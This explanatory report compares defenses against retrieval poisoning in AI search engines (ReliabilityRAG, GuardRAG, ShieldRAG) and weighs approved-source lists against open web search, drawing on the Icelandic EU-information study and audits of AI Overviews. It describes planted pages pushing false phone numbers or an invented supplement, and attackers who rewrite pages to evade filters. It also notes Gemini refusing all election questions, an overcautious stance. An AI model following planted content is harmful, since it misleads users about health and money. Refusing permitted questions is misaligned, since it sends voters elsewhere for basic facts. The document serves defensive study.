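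An attacker who reaches first place wins every tie under ReliabilityRAG, and ties are quite likely. In the three question collections, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved pages contained the right answer, so a list of ten would have two or three useful pages, and two planted pages could be enough to tie. Even one planted page beside three useful ones is a quarter of the relevant pages, which exceeds the theorem's limit. In the sampling experiments on news questions, the attack success rate was about 22% with the planted page in first place and 1% with it in last place. RobustRAG did better against a planted page in first place.

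The defense cannot help on a topic that no honest page covers. Germain's article would be the only point in the graph and so the largest set. Three planted pages praising an invented supplement would agree with one another, and the engine would drop any honest pages that never mention the supplement because they contain no answer. Xiang and colleagues consider the problem solvable only when useful honest pages outnumber hostile ones. An engine could treat a winning set of one or two pages as a warning sign, but an attacker could enlarge the set by publishing more pages.

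The majority can also be wrong when honest pages exist. If an airline's contact page ranks first but three planted posts below it give the same false phone number, the algorithm would choose the posts and drop the airline's page before the model writes its answer. It would also drop the first report of a product recall if several older pages called the product safe. Without the defence, the model would at least receive the conflicting pages, and it might take into account the airline's web address or the date of the recall.

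Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have several valid answers and no consistent majority. They suggest that an engine could look for several large sets and either summarize each view or ask the user what they meant. Telling the user when a highly ranked page disagrees with the chosen set would also be useful.

Requests for recommendations are harder still, because different answers don't always conflict. Suppose one page recommends the Austin restaurant Suerte, another El Naranjo, and a planted comment the invented Sol Azteca. If the test treats these as compatible, Sol Azteca joins the chosen set. If it treats them as contradictions, the honest pages conflict with one another, and two planted comments naming Sol Azteca form the largest set. Shen and colleagues argue that a planted product would contradict the honest pages, but they tested only factual questions and biographies.

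### Defenses from late 2026

In October, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, tested ReliabilityRAG against larger groups of planted pages, using GPT-4o with ten candidate pages. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need several facts, the attack on GPT-4o with ReliabilityRAG worked in 16% of cases with three planted pages and 46% with five, compared with 30% with five and no defense. ReliabilityRAG also raised the attack's success rate on another of the three collections and lowered it only slightly on the third. This is probably because it sometimes gave the model only planted pages, while an undefended GPT-4o could compare them with honest ones. The older Llama-2-13B was much easier to mislead, and for that model the defense reduced the success rate from 77% to 48%.

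GuardRAG, by contrast, treats agreement between pages as suspicious. It removes near-identical pages, groups the rest by similarity in meaning, and drops the most suspicious group of three or more pages. A group is more suspicious if it is large, closely matches the question and contains very similar pages. In the test with five planted pages, this cut the attack success rate on HotpotQA to 8%. In a separate test on Llama-2-13B, an attacker who knew the defense and chose varied planted pages raised the rate to 23%.

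Honest pages can also be very similar. When Jiao and colleagues added differently worded pages that supported the right answer, GuardRAG removed many of them, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, found the same problem in a detector that looks for influential words recurring across pages. Its false alarms rose from 13% to 39% when honest pages strongly agreed, although that test had only 17 sets of pages. Neither ReliabilityRAG, which favours pages that agree, nor these filters, which treat agreement as suspicious, check whether the pages come from different parties.

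*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, searches for more evidence. The model first answers from each page separately. The engine then runs a new search for each candidate answer, excluding the pages that produced the candidates, and the model weighs the new evidence against what it already knows. In one test, the researchers added up to five planted pages per question, made by a mix of three methods, to a system that retrieves five pages at a time. With five planted pages and the model Llama 3.1 8B, ShieldRAG answered 77% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset correctly, and the attack succeeded in 5% of cases. For RobustRAG, the figures were 29% and 58%. On HotpotQA, an attacker who kept rewriting the planted pages to get past the first filter raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 27%.

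Without retrieval, the same Llama model answered 81% of the Natural Questions correctly. ShieldRAG therefore resists attacks partly because the model could already answer many of the questions. The attack success rate rose from 5% to 14% when the researchers left out the step that draws on what the model learned in training. Its training data would contain nothing about a supplement invented last week, and a second search might find only more of the seller's pages.

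## Approved sources or the open web: a test in public information services

ReliabilityRAG and ShieldRAG weigh whatever pages a search returns. An engine could instead read only sources that someone has approved in advance, which would stop any attacker who can't publish there, but approved sources don't cover everything. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in Iceland in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. Their system answered about half the questions from an approved collection and about nine in ten from the open web, but reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers.

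### An archive from 2013 against open web search

The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefurinn, a government-funded but editorially independent website that explains the European Union to Icelanders. The site had been mostly dormant since 2013, but in 2026 the university was preparing to reopen it with an AI system before a referendum on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU.

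The service had no users yet, so a language model wrote 287 questions from material gathered by a local fact-checking project. The questions covered the arguments in the debate, policy, history, common misconceptions and comparisons with countries such as Norway. Google's Gemini answered each question twice. In one mode, it used about 670 articles that experts had written for the website between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the web, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted domains and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

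Five social science students who knew European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any source they considered unfit. The reviewers decided for themselves what the form's label "Not trustworthy" meant. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets (17 comments), opinion pieces (16) and secondary reports used where the original was available (15).

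| | Approved archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable, counting only answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |
| At least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The archive scored low mostly because it was missing material. In 87% of the cases where Gemini's answer failed to address the question, Gemini had said the archive didn't contain enough information.

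The last row is not a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag archive articles only as outdated. Editors had already vetted the archive, so the study assumes it is trustworthy and doesn't test it. The 35% also depends on individual judgment, since two reviewers both flagged a source in only six answers. The problem looks smaller per citation, because web answers cited about six sources each and reviewers flagged roughly 10% of them.

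The quality of the writing was little help to readers in spotting bad sources. Web answers with a flagged source did slightly worse than the others on addressing the question, reading well, staying in scope and avoiding made-up facts, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Two questions about the EU

Someone might ask about the Maastricht criteria, the economic conditions for adopting the euro. The archive has an article on them that a recent University of Iceland economics report cites as a source. When Gemini searched the web, it cited something else, and a reviewer remarked that the archive had a better source. (The researchers had deliberately left the archive off the list of trusted domains, so that they could judge the rest of the web separately.)

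Someone else might ask what would be on the August 29 ballot. The government's page, Ísland.is' *Public referendum 2026* (2026), explains in two sentences that the vote was on whether to resume negotiations and that the options were yes and no. No 2013 article in the archive could include this or the result. Voters rejected the proposal, as ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026) reports.

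An engine limited to a fixed collection of articles can't answer the second question, but one that searches a list of approved websites live could. The government's page would be an obvious choice for such a list.

The list of trusted domains has to be enforced, though, and a filter in the search tool would be much more reliable than a request in the prompt. In a separate experiment, Einarsson and colleagues ran the web searches with and without the list in the model's instructions. The trusted domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it.

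The same experiment shows how unstable a system's choice of sources can be. In the main test, Gemini never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the later runs, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The later runs used the same model and questions, and differed mainly in their output format and in taking place a few days later.

### AI Overviews without a planted attack

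The audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues shows how an engine that uses the open web performs when no researcher has planted content. They ran 55,393 trending US searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The rate was 26.6% for health and 7.5% for politics. About half of the searches were about sports, so the overall rate may be quite different for everyday searches.

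The overviews' sources averaged 0.73 on a credibility score for news sites that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. However, half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms. The top three results averaged 0.75, slightly higher than the overviews' sources, so someone who used to read only the top results doesn't get more credible sources from the overviews.

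The cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims. This includes 2.7% that the pages contradicted and 1.4% on which they conflicted with one another. Social media pages that the researchers couldn't read may have supported some of the 11.0%. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%.

A later study of health questions found much weaker support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google in September with 3,611 questions from a test for medical chatbots, and Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations, with a margin from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

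In the earlier audit, the cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, but that figure came from only 74 overviews on trending topics. The medical questions were far more detailed, averaging 44 words. The two teams used different software to check the claims. The second team's was stricter than human readers, and the 56.7% figure is an estimate adjusted for this. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the results were similar for shorter questions.

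The studies disagree less about source quality than they seem to. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' sources with only the top five ordinary results, and found the overviews' sources slightly worse on four of six criteria. The earlier audit also found that the highest-ranked results were at least as credible as the overviews' sources.

Better sources may not make the answers more accurate. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with citations on criteria written by doctors (40.4% of the available points against 39.2%). The model may have relied mostly on its training, or it may have written the answer first and found citations afterward. An approved source list would still keep out a planted page, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes without reading any page.

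### Approved sources first, then the open web

A mixed design would search the approved sources first, use the open web only when they don't answer the question, and tell the user when it has done so. Nobody tested this in Iceland. If the system had searched the web only for the 51.5% of questions that the archive failed to answer, and reviewers had objected to those answers at the same 35% rate, roughly 18% of all answers would have had a flagged web source. Coverage should have been slightly better than with web search alone, because among the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both modes, the archive answered 8 that the web search did not.

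The system would need to detect when the archive had failed. The obvious signal is Gemini's statement that it lacked information, but this statement appeared in 70% of the archive answers, including many that reviewers accepted. Using it as the trigger would raise the estimate from 18% to about 25% and still miss some failures.

The fallback is weakest against a deliberate attack, because questions that approved sources don't cover would go to the open web, and those are the questions on which a planted page has the least competition. A parent who asked about Ulvexa, the invented supplement, would get nothing from approved medical sites and then an answer based on the seller's page. The label would have to be specific, such as "No medical source mentions this product, and the following comes from the company selling it". For a drug or supplement, it would be safer to have no fallback.

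Wahl.chat, which has been in public use in Germany, is a version of the mixed design. It answers questions about political parties from their election programs. According to TUM's *Wahl.chat*, the service also uses Perplexity to add other sources, such as news portals, for context. heise online's *Bundestag election* describes this added context as a separate assessment that users can request after reading the party's position. That separation makes it easier to see which statements come from the party.

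Even the approved documents didn't guarantee correct answers. Researchers at TU Dortmund compared wahl.chat with the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting guide that records the parties' positions, and found that wahl.chat gave the opposite answer in about 6% of cases. The Wahl-O-Mat lists the Greens as in favor of ending higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but when asked on different days, wahl.chat sometimes answered that they were opposed and sometimes that they were neutral. It used GPT-4o, so a current model might do better.

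### Stricter rules for money, elections and health

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, uses only approved sources to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. *GOV.UK Chat launches* (Government Digital Service, 2026) announced its release in May, and in August the chatbot still used only GOV.UK guidance. In the pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy was 90% and that it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If both figures apply to the same questions, about 79% of those questions got an accurate answer. Many of the answers counted as inaccurate were only incomplete.

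The chatbot's guardrails stopped all 508 attempts by users to trick it into a harmful answer. Those attempts came through the chat window, so they don't show what would happen if someone altered a source page. An attacker would have to get false text into official guidance, which is much harder than posting a comment on Reddit.

However, official sources didn't prevent mistakes about money. LITRG, a group that works on tax for people with low incomes, asked the GOV.UK chatbot whether capital gains tax was due on a house given to a sister (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot said no, although tax may be due because the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. The group tried only a few questions. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries* adds that the chatbot doesn't use the tax authority's manuals, so it is unlikely to help with anything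 beyond basic questions.

Some companies have chosen not to answer questions about elections. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a test on German elections, rated Gemini best on political questions because it refused all of them. Refusing avoids bias, but it sends voters elsewhere for basic facts. Answering only from election authorities and party programs would be more useful, and the Ísland.is page shows how simple the right answer can be.

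For health, stricter rules are still mostly proposals. Agnoli and colleagues want Google to prefer academic and government sites, and to turn AI overviews off or refer people to a doctor for questions that are too complex or risky. Google was doing little of this in September. Overviews appeared for nearly every question, and 17.6% of those on high-risk questions cited no source, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. They handled emergencies fairly well, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of cases.

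### Who gets left off the list

An approved list could shut out many small publishers. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the 100 most-cited sites supplied 57.1% of the overviews' citations, and 7,366 other sites supplied the remaining 42.9%. A list of only those 100 sites would exclude all the others, regardless of quality. Engines already favor established sources to some extent. *Navigating the Shift*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, found that community and social media pages made up 34% of Google's sources on consumer electronics, but only 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Independent media and review sites, which can be small, made up much of the difference.

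A publisher that loses a citation loses few visitors, since hardly anyone clicks on citations. The loss matters more to a small company that needs the engine to mention it at all, and a labelled fallback would preserve its chance of being mentioned. There is little reason to have an approved list for restaurants or software, where approved sources are scarce and mistakes do little harm. Dropping forum pages also removes accounts of first-hand experience.

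Even people who live in a country can overlook important local sources. The Icelandic list came from a fact-checking project run by a doctoral student at the same university. The list's section on news outlets included an Irish fishing publication and the Irish branch of the European Movement, which promotes European integration, but omitted RÚV, which the public rated the most politically independent of 11 Icelandic outlets. If the system had enforced the list, it could not have cited RÚV.

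Sources of minority opinion are harder to judge because their suitability depends on the question. Reviewers often flagged Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, yet someone who asks why some Icelanders oppose joining needs to hear from opponents. One reviewer flagged a page as a source of facts but called it very appropriate for an answer about the public debate. An engine could approve partisan sites solely as evidence of what their side believes. Someone would still have to decide which sites are partisan, as with lists that exclude state propaganda. The reviewers' own views on the EU may have influenced their flags.

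Einarsson and colleagues are wary of giving a public body that power. They suggest letting users choose which kinds of site to search, or having independent experts label sources. They also propose a second model that checks each cited page against explicit criteria. They haven't tested any of these. Choosing sites would help people who know the subject, but a parent asking about an unfamiliar supplement may not know which to pick.

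Approved lists also go out of date. All 18 flags on the Icelandic archive, which had gone 13 years without updates, were for old information. GOV.UK has an advantage because the government has to keep its guidance current whether or not people use the chatbot. A service without such a publisher needs money for editors, and Evrópuvefurinn's funding had lapsed between campaigns.

Finally, approving a whole domain can let in text that the publisher didn't write. The Icelandic list included English Wikipedia, though only "for orientation", and several reviewers objected to Wikipedia because anyone can edit it. The list also included the gov.uk domain, which covers a government blog where members of the public post comments. Approving only part of a site can avoid this problem. On the news site Vísir, which was not on the list, every page that reviewers called untrustworthy was an opinion piece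 sent in by a member of the public. Vísir keeps those pieces in a separate section, so an engine could approve its news reports without them.
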